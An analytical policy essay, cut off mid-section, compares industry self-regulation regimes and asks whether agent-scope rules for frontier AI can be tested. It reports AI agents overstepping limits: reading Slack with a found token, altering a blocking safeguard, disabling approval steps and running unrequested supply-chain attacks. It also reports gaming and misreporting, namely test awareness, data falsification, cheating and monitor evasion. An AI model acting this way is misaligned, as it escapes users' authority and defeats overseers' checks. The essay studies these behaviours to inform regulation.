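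US agencies have negotiated rules since 1983, when the Federal Aviation Administration tried negotiating one on pilots' flight and rest times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*. An agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, campaign groups and its own staff, which tries to agree on a draft in public meetings. The agency usually proposes that draft, takes comments from everyone else and issues the final rule itself. The regulator and the industry's critics thus help to write the text, unlike in Australia, where the industry drafts it and the regulator judges the result.

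Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, out of about 47,600 rules in total since 1983. Twelve came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the procedure most, so he compared those twelve with the EPA's other rules:

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison group |
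|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time to complete | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all EPA rules, 35% of significant ones |

The times for the comparison group come from an earlier study by Kerwin and Furlong, which covered roughly the most substantial 15% of EPA rules from the late 1980s. Coglianese doubted that negotiation saved the three months or so that the comparison suggests. He measured from the EPA's announcement of a negotiation, while Kerwin and Furlong measured from when a rule entered the agency's internal system. For four negotiated rules that both studies measured, his method gave a time more than four months shorter. Three other negotiations were unfinished, and if the EPA had completed them all on the last day of 1996, the average for negotiated rules would have risen to 1,129 days. The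 negotiations also took much more of the participants' working time.

Coglianese found that the usual benchmark for lawsuits, that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, was far too high. In court records for 1987 to 1991, he found 411 cases for 1,568 rules, or 26%. For significant rules under two major statutes, the rate between 1980 and 1991 was 77 out of 220, or 35%. He traced the 80% figure, which officials and scholars often repeated, to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it.

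Twelve rules is a very small sample. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% chance of being challenged in court, independently of the others, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about 21% of the time, so Coglianese's figures can't establish that negotiation provokes lawsuits. They are much stronger evidence against a government review's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time.

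Some of the groups that sued had taken part in the talks. An asbestos trade association signed the concluding statement of the negotiations on asbestos in schools, then challenged the final rule and lost. The American Petroleum Institute helped negotiate a rule on cleaner petrol and sued within ten days of its publication. Other groups sued after being left out, such as the tank truck companies' association, which had no seat on the committee even though the petrol rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried. Australia's codes carry a similar risk because they bind companies that never joined the association that wrote them.

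Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, called the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He objected that events outside the talks had delayed some rules. For instance, Congress amended the Clean Air Act while the EPA was working on a negotiated rule about leaking chemical equipment, and the agency made the agreement part of a larger rule. Coglianese replied that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. Harter also complained that the study treated very different lawsuits alike. He was partly right, because most of the objections to that larger rule concerned parts that the committee had never discussed, although companies also challenged some of what it had agreed.

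Harter later argued that negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had given no credible evidence for this. Coglianese seems to be right about speed and litigation, at least in disputing the large benefits that supporters had claimed. But a slow rule that ends up in court could still reduce pollution, and Coglianese did not set out to measure whether companies obeyed the rules.

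### Chemical companies without an inspector

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the US chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

The six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress every year and reported it to the industry's trade association. No outsider had to verify the reports. A board member said the approach had "no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

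*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. The data came from a public register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the factories.

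A simple comparison of tonnages would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others and large plants release more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They then estimated the emissions to be expected from a plant of a given size, separately for each part of the industry and each year:

expected emissions = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²

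Here *s* is the plant's size in employees, and *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values that best fit the plants in that sector. A plant's score is its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, so a positive score means it emits more than similar plants. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size, and a fall from one year to the next is an improvement.

Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their sector already, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after the programme began than they had before.

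King and Lenox found no evidence that membership of Responsible Care sped up improvement, but their results are not strong enough to conclude that it made members worse. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it has little chance of detecting an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, or the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members.

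One explanation is that the programme worked as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record could join, do little, and still share the reputation of the careful companies, because outsiders could not easily tell them apart. AI developers could use a code in the same way. The GPAI Code also lets companies set many of their own limits, although its signatories answer to a regulator with legal powers.

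King and Lenox contrasted the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessments to the Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The institute also involved fewer companies than the chemical programme, and government regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

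The chemical industry later moved some way towards this. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves?

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when a public commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance, using a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and much less likely if they had often broken the rules in the past.

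An earlier paper by the same researchers, on an EPA self-policing programme, found much the same divide. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that after companies promised to police themselves, abnormal releases of toxic pollution fell on average. The effect was strong among facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no sign of it among those with worse ones. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that made the promise, which was presumably part of the attraction but could be a mistake when the company has a bad record.

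Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is awkward for regimes that depend on the threat of imposed rules. A company that signs because the regulator is about to impose something worse may have no reason to do the work afterwards.

The finding could partly reflect which companies volunteer, because a company that promises to police itself under no threat may have been planning to comply anyway. Self-regulation worked under conditions that included close surveillance, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement. For AI codes, this suggests that the threat that gets companies to negotiate can't replace inspection after they sign.

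### Three regimes with a public authority behind them

In all of the following regimes, industry drafted rules and public authorities held some power, but the regimes differed in how breaches were discovered and what consequences followed.

| | Australian telecommunications codes | US electricity reliability standards | EU disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | An industry association | Industry experts working through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Online platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and others, with guidance from the Commission |
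| Backstop | The regulator can write a standard | A federal regulator can reject a standard or order NERC to draft one | None at first, later the duties in the Digital Services Act |
| Who could detect a breach | Customers, an ombudsman and the regulator | Regional auditors, the companies themselves and investigators after a power cut | The companies themselves, researchers and, since July 2025, independent auditors |
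| Sanction | Until the 2025 reform, a penalty only for disobeying a direction to comply | Fines for the breach itself | None for breaking the code, but fines for breaching the Act |

**Telecommunications.** Australia's telecommunications codes date from a 1997 law and closely resemble its online safety codes. The main consumer code covers areas such as sales, bills and customers who fall behind on payments. For most of the codes' history, a phone company that broke one could expect a formal warning or a direction to comply from the Australian Communications and Media Authority. A court could impose a penalty only if the company then disobeyed the direction, and the maximum was A$250,000.

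The consequences were much heavier when a regulator could act outside the codes. In 2021 the Federal Court ordered Telstra, the country's largest phone company, to pay A$50 million for selling contracts to more than 100 Indigenous customers, many of whom couldn't afford them. The competition and consumer regulator brought that case under general consumer law, which doesn't require a direction first. The government also lost confidence in the industry's rules on financial hardship and told the communications regulator to write a standard on the subject, which took effect in March 2024.

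Australia's Parliament changed the system for phone companies in 2025. They now have to comply with a registered code whether or not the regulator has directed them to, and the maximum penalty has risen to about A$10 million. The government's main argument was that under the old system a company could break a code, stop when told to, and pay nothing for the harm it had already done to customers. It is too early to tell whether the change has made companies behave better. Under the online safety codes that now cover AI chatbots, a company still does not have to comply until the regulator directs it to.

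**Electricity.** On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off electricity to about 50 million people. Power lines had touched overgrown trees, and a fault in an alarm system left operators unaware of the problem. NERC, the industry's reliability body, already had relevant rules, but they were voluntary. A joint American and Canadian inquiry found that companies had broken several of them and recommended making them binding.

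Congress passed a law in 2005 to make reliability standards for the electric grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) still drafts the standards, and companies and other interested groups vote on them. They bind American companies only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can't rewrite a standard, but it can send one back or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject. When FERC ruled on the first 107 standards in 2007, it approved 83 and asked for changes to 56 of those.

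FERC has also set deadlines. After gunmen damaged a large substation in California in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to submit a standard on physical security within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. The process took about 260 days from order to approval, compared with an average of 1,013 for the negotiated EPA rules, although the quickest of those took 290. But the subject was narrow, and NERC already had a permanent organisation for writing standards.

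The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Regional bodies audit the main grid operators about every three years. Companies report many violations themselves, perhaps because an auditor may find them anyway and an honest report can reduce the fine.

The regime has also left serious gaps. Cold weather caused widespread power cuts in Texas in February 2011, and federal investigators recommended that power stations prepare better for winter. The industry responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August. FERC had the power to order such a standard ten years earlier but did not use it.

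**Disinformation.** The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement with companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter. A stronger version followed in 2022, with commitments to cut advertising revenue for disinformation, work with fact-checkers and give researchers data. That year the EU also adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Following a code can help a platform show that it has done so.

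Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, three months before the main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that its legal obligations remained. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million for its misleading blue ticks, its poor register of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers, all of which the Act covers. X remained bound by the Act, but leaving the code freed it from commitments that existed only there.

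In February 2025 the Commission accepted the code as an official code of conduct under the Act, which meant that from July auditors would check whether signatories kept their commitments. Signatories could choose which commitments to accept, and in January, before that decision, Google had told the Commission that it would drop those on fact-checking. Companies sign the GPAI Code by whole chapters rather than individual commitments, but xAI still avoided two of the three chapters.

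### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

Negotiated rules changed conduct most convincingly where outsiders could inspect the companies. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King looks back on his research and also lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes, adding that the more successful ones often use third parties to carry it out. Frontier AI meets this condition only in part. The GPAI Code requires outside evaluators for some models, and the Commission can test models itself. But frontier developers, unlike American grid operators, are not audited by a public body on a regular schedule, and up to December 2026 the Commission had mostly relied on written questions.

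A breach also needs to carry a penalty in itself. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the AI Act, though it has not yet done so. In Australia, a breach of the 2024 standard on illegal material carries such a penalty, but a breach of the industry's own codes does not.

Companies should also know what will happen if they refuse to agree. Harter thought an agency's negotiator could help by explaining what the agency would probably do if the talks failed, which *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024) calls the "default option". Frontier developers in Europe have a fairly clear default, since the Act's duties apply whether or not they sign. In Australia the default is that the regulator writes the standard, and the refusals of 2023 made that threat believable. Short and Toffel's results suggest that this condition alone may have a limited effect.

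Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, which should make them easier to watch, but they compete much harder and gain more from releasing a product first. Their records so far are mixed. OpenAI and Google signed the GPAI Code but had still not published the required training data summaries by March 2026. Failing to publish a summary is much less serious than a history of pollution violations, but it is a reason for regulators not to relax scrutiny of a company merely because it has signed.

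Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the need for good measurements. Everyone notices a blackout, and an inspector can measure the distance between a power line and a tree. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because American law required factories to publish their emissions, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. AI developers have no comparable public register. Their incident reports to the AI Office cover only what a company notices and recognises as serious. The reports don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, so researchers could not use them to test whether companies that signed a code had safer models than those that refused.

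## Can a requirement on AI behaviour be written and tested precisely enough to enforce?

A regulator can probably write a rule on AI behaviour clearly enough to punish an obvious breach once someone finds it. Showing in advance that a model will obey the rule is much harder, and current tests can't exclude rare failures.

A simple requirement for AI agents might be that "the system must not act outside the scope its user authorised." This would clearly prohibit an agent from breaking into a supplier's network to collect invoices an accountant had asked for. Most cases are less obvious, and whether an agent has breached the requirement depends on what counts as scope, an action and authorisation.

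### Drafting the rule

Some realistic cases appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published when it released its flagship model in September. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use of its models and simulated how Astra would have handled the final step. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the responses as serious misbehaviour. They included these three:

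- A user asked why notifications were arriving twice. The model found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages.
- A user asked for emergency changes and told the model to release them from unreviewed code. When a safeguard blocked the release, the model altered the safeguard.
- A user asked for an hourly helper to repair and merge code. The model gave the helper wider permissions than the job needed and switched off the approval step for each action.

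A narrow definition of scope would include only the systems and accounts the user names. The Slack case would then be a breach, because nobody had mentioned the token. But this definition would also prohibit a lot of useful work, since people seldom list every file a task requires. A broader definition would add whatever a reasonable person would expect the task to involve. A company could then argue that anyone investigating duplicate notifications would expect the agent to read some messages.

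Even specialists leave gaps when they define scope, and an accountant in a hurry will leave much larger ones. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents also had live internet access for downloading tools, but AISI hadn't told them how they could and couldn't use it. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, took two unsanctioned actions, and that AISI thinks the omission may have contributed.

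An agent's violation rate depends on what counts as one action. An agent might issue 2,000 commands during one task and use one of them to break into a stranger's computer. Its violation rate would be 0.05% per command but 100% per task. The rule should use the rate per task, because a company could otherwise lower its rate by having the agent work in smaller steps. Attempted break-ins should also count as violations, since an attempt may fail only because the target was well protected.

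Authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it. In the second of OpenAI's cases, the user had asked for the unreviewed release, but her employer may not have allowed her to waive the review. The rule also needs to define what counts as approval. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking a system and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

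A workable draft might therefore read:

> For each task, the system may use only the accounts, data and computer systems that the user has named or that a reasonable person in the user's position would expect the task to require. It may go further only after a person entitled to grant access has approved the specific action. An automated reply is not approval. An attempt to go further without approval counts as a breach.

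Under this draft, the helper with excessive permissions is fairly clearly a breach. Whether the altered safeguard is a breach depends on the user's position in her company, and the Slack case still depends on what a reasonable person would expect.

### Who decides the unclear cases?

OpenAI's monitor applied a similar test, counting behaviour as serious if "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to" it. The monitor was an AI model. Some automation is unavoidable at this scale, but automated judges produce false alarms.

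Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks and exceeds its scope in 1,000 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable tasks. It will correctly flag 900 tasks and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any monitor for rare misconduct. People would have to review the flagged tasks, and the company would have a reason to dismiss close cases if it employed the reviewers.

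The regulator could instead let the company decide first, then check a random sample of its decisions and rule on any disputes. If it published its rulings, they would gradually settle what a reasonable person expects of an agent. That would take years, though, and agents might be doing quite different work by then.

### A precise rule or a broad one

A company could get round a rule made up only of precise terms. If an agent may use only the systems its user has named, the company can have every user authorise "any system the agent can reach" in its terms of service. The agent would then always stay within its scope, and the rule would protect nobody. The phrase about a reasonable person makes this loophole harder to use, because few people expect an agent to read their colleagues' private messages. But it also lets the company dispute, in every case, what a reasonable person would expect.

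One compromise is to make the rule precise where the harm is greatest. No user can authorise an agent to enter a hospital's network without the hospital's consent, so the standard could prohibit that whatever the terms of service say. It could also prohibit an agent from disabling a program that monitors it. Everything else would fall under the broader wording, and a first breach of that wording might lead to an order to fix the problem rather than a fine. Many disputes would remain, but fewer would be about the most dangerous conduct.

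Any list of prohibited acts also has to be updated as products change. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes that systems can be bounded at deployment and that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards. But if an agent's owner later connects it to a new payment service, it can do things that nobody assessed.

### How many tests would show that a model complies?

As an absolute ban is one that every developer will probably break eventually, a regulator might set a maximum failure rate instead. Say the limit is one task in 1,000. Testers run the model on *n* tasks and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is

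(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The testers need to find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. The expression equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

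A popular agent could carry out a million tasks a day, and the limit would then allow 1,000 failures every day. Stricter limits soon become expensive to test. A typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built as a hacking test, cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Those runs took a median of 15.4 hours, so simpler tests would be much cheaper.

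| Maximum failure rate | Clean runs needed | Failures allowed per million tasks | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | about $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | about $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | about $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 | about $500 million |

The standard must also specify who has to prove what. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that its model fails at most once in 1,000 tasks, a single failure in 3,000 runs is too many, and the developer would have to extend the test to about 4,750 runs with no second failure. Even a compliant model can easily fail the 3,000-run test. One that fails once in 2,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs.

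If the regulator has to prove a breach with the same confidence, it needs at least seven failures in 3,000 runs. A model that fails at twice the permitted rate would reach seven in only about 39% of such tests. With between one and six failures, neither side can prove its case, so the clause on the burden of proof could matter more than the limit, and developers have good reason to negotiate hard over it.

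A single rate also counts a trivial overreach the same as a break-in. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's responses as serious, which is within a limit of 1 in 1,000. It flagged another 13.62% for less serious problems, such as overstating success. If those counted too, the rate would be more than 100 times the limit. A regulator could reasonably set a rate for minor overreach and treat any single break-in as a breach. The 3/*n* calculation would still help it decide whether to let a developer release a model, but the developer couldn't use a good test result to excuse a later break-in.

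### One model, several failure rates

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and results for Astra vary widely between tests. For its test, reported on 28 September 2026, AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often it completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and they were outside the scope of the challenges. According to Help Net Security, Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

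AISI had deliberately made the conditions tempting. The challenges were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and other AI models simulated everything the agent encountered, so no real system was at risk. A regulator therefore can't use the result to estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. But the result does show that the model would sometimes exceed its scope under pressure, at least in a simulation.

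OpenAI's own tests give a very different impression:

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, simulated cybersecurity challenges | Completing an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI, office tasks with a barrier | Trying to get round the barrier | 19% | 64% |
| OpenAI, realistic workplace applications | Any of several unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 3.4% | 18.8% |
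| OpenAI, simulated internal coding tasks | A serious flag from the monitor | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| OpenAI, very hard hacking problems with planted bait | A substantial attack on the bait | 0% | 55.4% |

Astra did much worse than Sol in AISI's test but better in all of OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its new model was safer, but it also published failures, and its tests measured different things from AISI's. A developer negotiating a standard would prefer the coding simulation, in which Astra would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 and Sol would not. Both would fail by a wide margin under AISI's test. The choice of test therefore largely determines how strict the rule is, and a regulator that leaves that choice to the industry gives up much of its power to refuse a weak draft.

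Small changes in the wording of instructions affect test results too. Before the release, AISI reported that Astra had misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in scope. (The later figure of 29.2% is more than double this rate, perhaps because AISI had changed the test or its way of counting.) When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs, which is still four times a limit of 1 in 1,000.

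### Why real use is different

Testers can't list every situation an agent will meet. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. After Anthropic improved the system, it performed much better in the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The staff there evidently treated it differently, and its good results at Anthropic hadn't predicted the losses.

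Tests may also be less independent than they seem. A developer that runs 30 tasks 100 times each has 3,000 runs but only 30 situations. An agent might exceed its scope whenever it meets one unusual login error, and if none of the 30 tasks includes that error, every run will pass. The formula would still give 1 in 1,000. In real use, every customer whose software produced the error could have the same problem on the same day.

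OpenAI's coding simulation tries to reduce this gap by starting from tasks its staff actually set. When an AI judge compared Astra's simulated responses with the originals, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI's engineers use agents differently from the public, and the company describes the results as more useful for judging risk within the company.

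### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is some evidence that its better behaviour wasn't due only to recognising the test.

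Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much more awareness of being tested. Astra mentioned that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra so often recognised the test and Apollo had only three days to examine the model.

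Suppose, pessimistically, that a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves normally in the rest. Its real failure rate is then the measured rate divided by (1 − *a*). This is twice the measured rate if the model recognises half the tests, and 100 times the measured rate if it recognises 99% of them.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly called parts of their environment simulated and then acted outside their scope, so a rule on scope probably shouldn't accept "the model thought it was a test" as a defence.

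More realistic tests would help, but capable agents are good at finding clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Counts of how often models recognise a test also rely on what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could control that reasoning better than Sol could, so a model might recognise a test without mentioning it there.

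### Faulty tests

A company facing a fine would look for mistakes in the test and would often find some. AISI built the Zero Energy test with a security company, SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Even so, a network configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models still showed impressive abilities, but a lawyer could argue that the test was easier than AISI had claimed.

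Errors in a test's setup can also encourage the behaviour under investigation. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI said misconfigurations in its earlier test sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. It accepted that its design choices partly enabled what the agents did, though it hadn't anticipated how far they would go. A developer could reasonably object to a penalty based on a task that looked impossible to complete within the rules.

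Public benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after the release because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. It also warned that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench even if they are no more useful. AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, so cheating may account for part of some high scores.

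Tests can still provide useful evidence. A regulator could keep full records of each run, let the developer inspect the set-up before imposing any penalty, and repeat the test after correcting any fault. These steps would slow enforcement, but a finding that still held after them would be much harder to overturn.

### Rules that depend less on one test

A standard could require developers to use "state of the art" methods for keeping agents within scope, without naming any. The duty would become stricter as methods improved, with no new negotiation. But the best available method may not be good enough. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, still tried to get round barriers in 19% of runs in the company's office test. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had left out its other safeguards. Even so, a developer could match that result and claim to be as good as the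 industry's leader. The largest companies would also mostly determine what counted as the state of the art.

Thresholds revised on a schedule give companies more certainty, but the schedule can easily be too slow. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A standard that treated success on that test as a distant warning level, reviewed once a year, would have been out of date before its first review. It would be safer to revise a threshold whenever a model passes it, as well as on fixed dates. The same problem affects the thresholds that developers set for themselves under the GPAI Code.

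A safety case is more flexible. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. For the rule on scope, a developer might argue that its agent can't break into other networks, that it wouldn't try, or that monitoring would stop it in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, and the regulator could challenge the weakest one instead of relying on a single score.

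The first of those arguments is becoming unavailable. In 2024 AISI published a template for showing that a system lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but a developer could hardly use it for a model that solves Zero Energy. The developer then has to argue from the model's inclinations, which tests measure badly, or from monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to, so the monitoring argument also has a serious gap. A safety case would at least make that gap visible, provided the regulator's staff understood the case well enough to object.

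Process requirements are easier to check. For example, a standard could require an agent to ask its user before making a purchase or sending certain messages. In OpenAI's workplace tests, such instructions cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The requirement would probably have been well worth having for Sol, the older model, but would have made little difference to Astra, so a company could keep following the procedure long after it had stopped doing much good.

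Procedures also depend on the people who carry them out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations. They call for regulation that puts real accountability ahead of "procedural compliance". The studies cover many kinds of AI work rather than frontier safety in particular, but the concern seems at least as relevant there.

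### Making a bad product unprofitable to submit

Another approach uses the developer's own knowledge. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can design a test that only compliant companies would want to take. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. The company should expect to make money if it follows the rule and lose money if it breaks it.

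Suppose a regulator wants a model to exceed its scope in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks. A company pays $5 million to apply, and may earn $100 million if its model completes 3,000 test tasks without exceeding its scope, but nothing if it fails once. A model that fails once in 500 tasks has about a 0.25% chance of passing, so its developer can expect to earn $250,000, far less than the fee. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance, so its developer can expect to earn $74 million. At the regulator's limit, the expected earnings are almost exactly $5 million. The regulator doesn't need to know any company's true failure rate, because a company that knows its own rate is too high has no reason to apply.

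Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can separate the two groups only under a strict mathematical condition, which in practice means that a company must not be able to combine products that break the rule into a service that passes. A single limit on scope failures satisfies this condition, but a checklist usually doesn't.

Suppose a standard requires an agent to exceed its scope in fewer than 1% of tasks and wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of legitimate tasks. One model exceeds its scope 1.8% of the time and never wrongly refuses. Another never exceeds its scope but wrongly refuses 1.8% of the time. Each model breaks one limit. If the company randomly sends half its customers' tasks to each model, both rates fall to 0.9% and the service passes, although neither model has improved.

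The regulator could prevent this by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 1%. But that would exclude an honest company whose single model has 0.6% for each rate, well within both original limits. Singh and colleagues show that the regulator can't fully avoid this choice when the condition fails. This is useful to know before drafting a standard, because many real standards are checklists.

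The approach also assumes that companies respond rationally to expected profits and know how their own models behave. The second assumption is doubtful for frontier developers, who are often surprised by their models. A wealthy company might also risk a fee it can easily afford to lose. More seriously, the scheme would reward a developer whose model recognises the test and behaves well only during it. A regulator could reduce that risk by tying the licence to the model's behaviour on a random sample of tasks from real use after release, but the developer holds the records of that use.

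## How can a regulator find out what the developer knows?

A developer knows far more than its regulator about what its models can do, what its staff did to control them, and which models it runs internally. This information asymmetry weakens the regulator both when it negotiates a rule and when it tries to enforce it.

Suppose a regulator wants agents to ask permission before they touch any system the user hasn't named, and developers reply that this would interrupt one task in five. The developers can measure this themselves, but the regulator must either trust their figure or pay for tests. After an agent breaks into a network, a regulator that doesn't know what the model can do will also find it hard to judge whether the developer should have expected the break-in.

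The regulator sees just as little of the developer's conduct. A company might claim that reviewing its agents' records would cost $50 million a year, even though it already reviews most of them. If the final rule requires "reasonable steps", the best evidence of what the company did will be its own logs and emails, which it has little reason to volunteer.

A trade association could readily agree to strict limits on products if its members used their most capable models only internally, where those limits wouldn't apply. Enforcement would miss those models because customers and competitors can't complain about a system they have never heard of.

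Closing one of these gaps may not help close the others. For example, testing can show that a model can break into a website, but not that it did so last June or when the company found out.

### The Medicare portal

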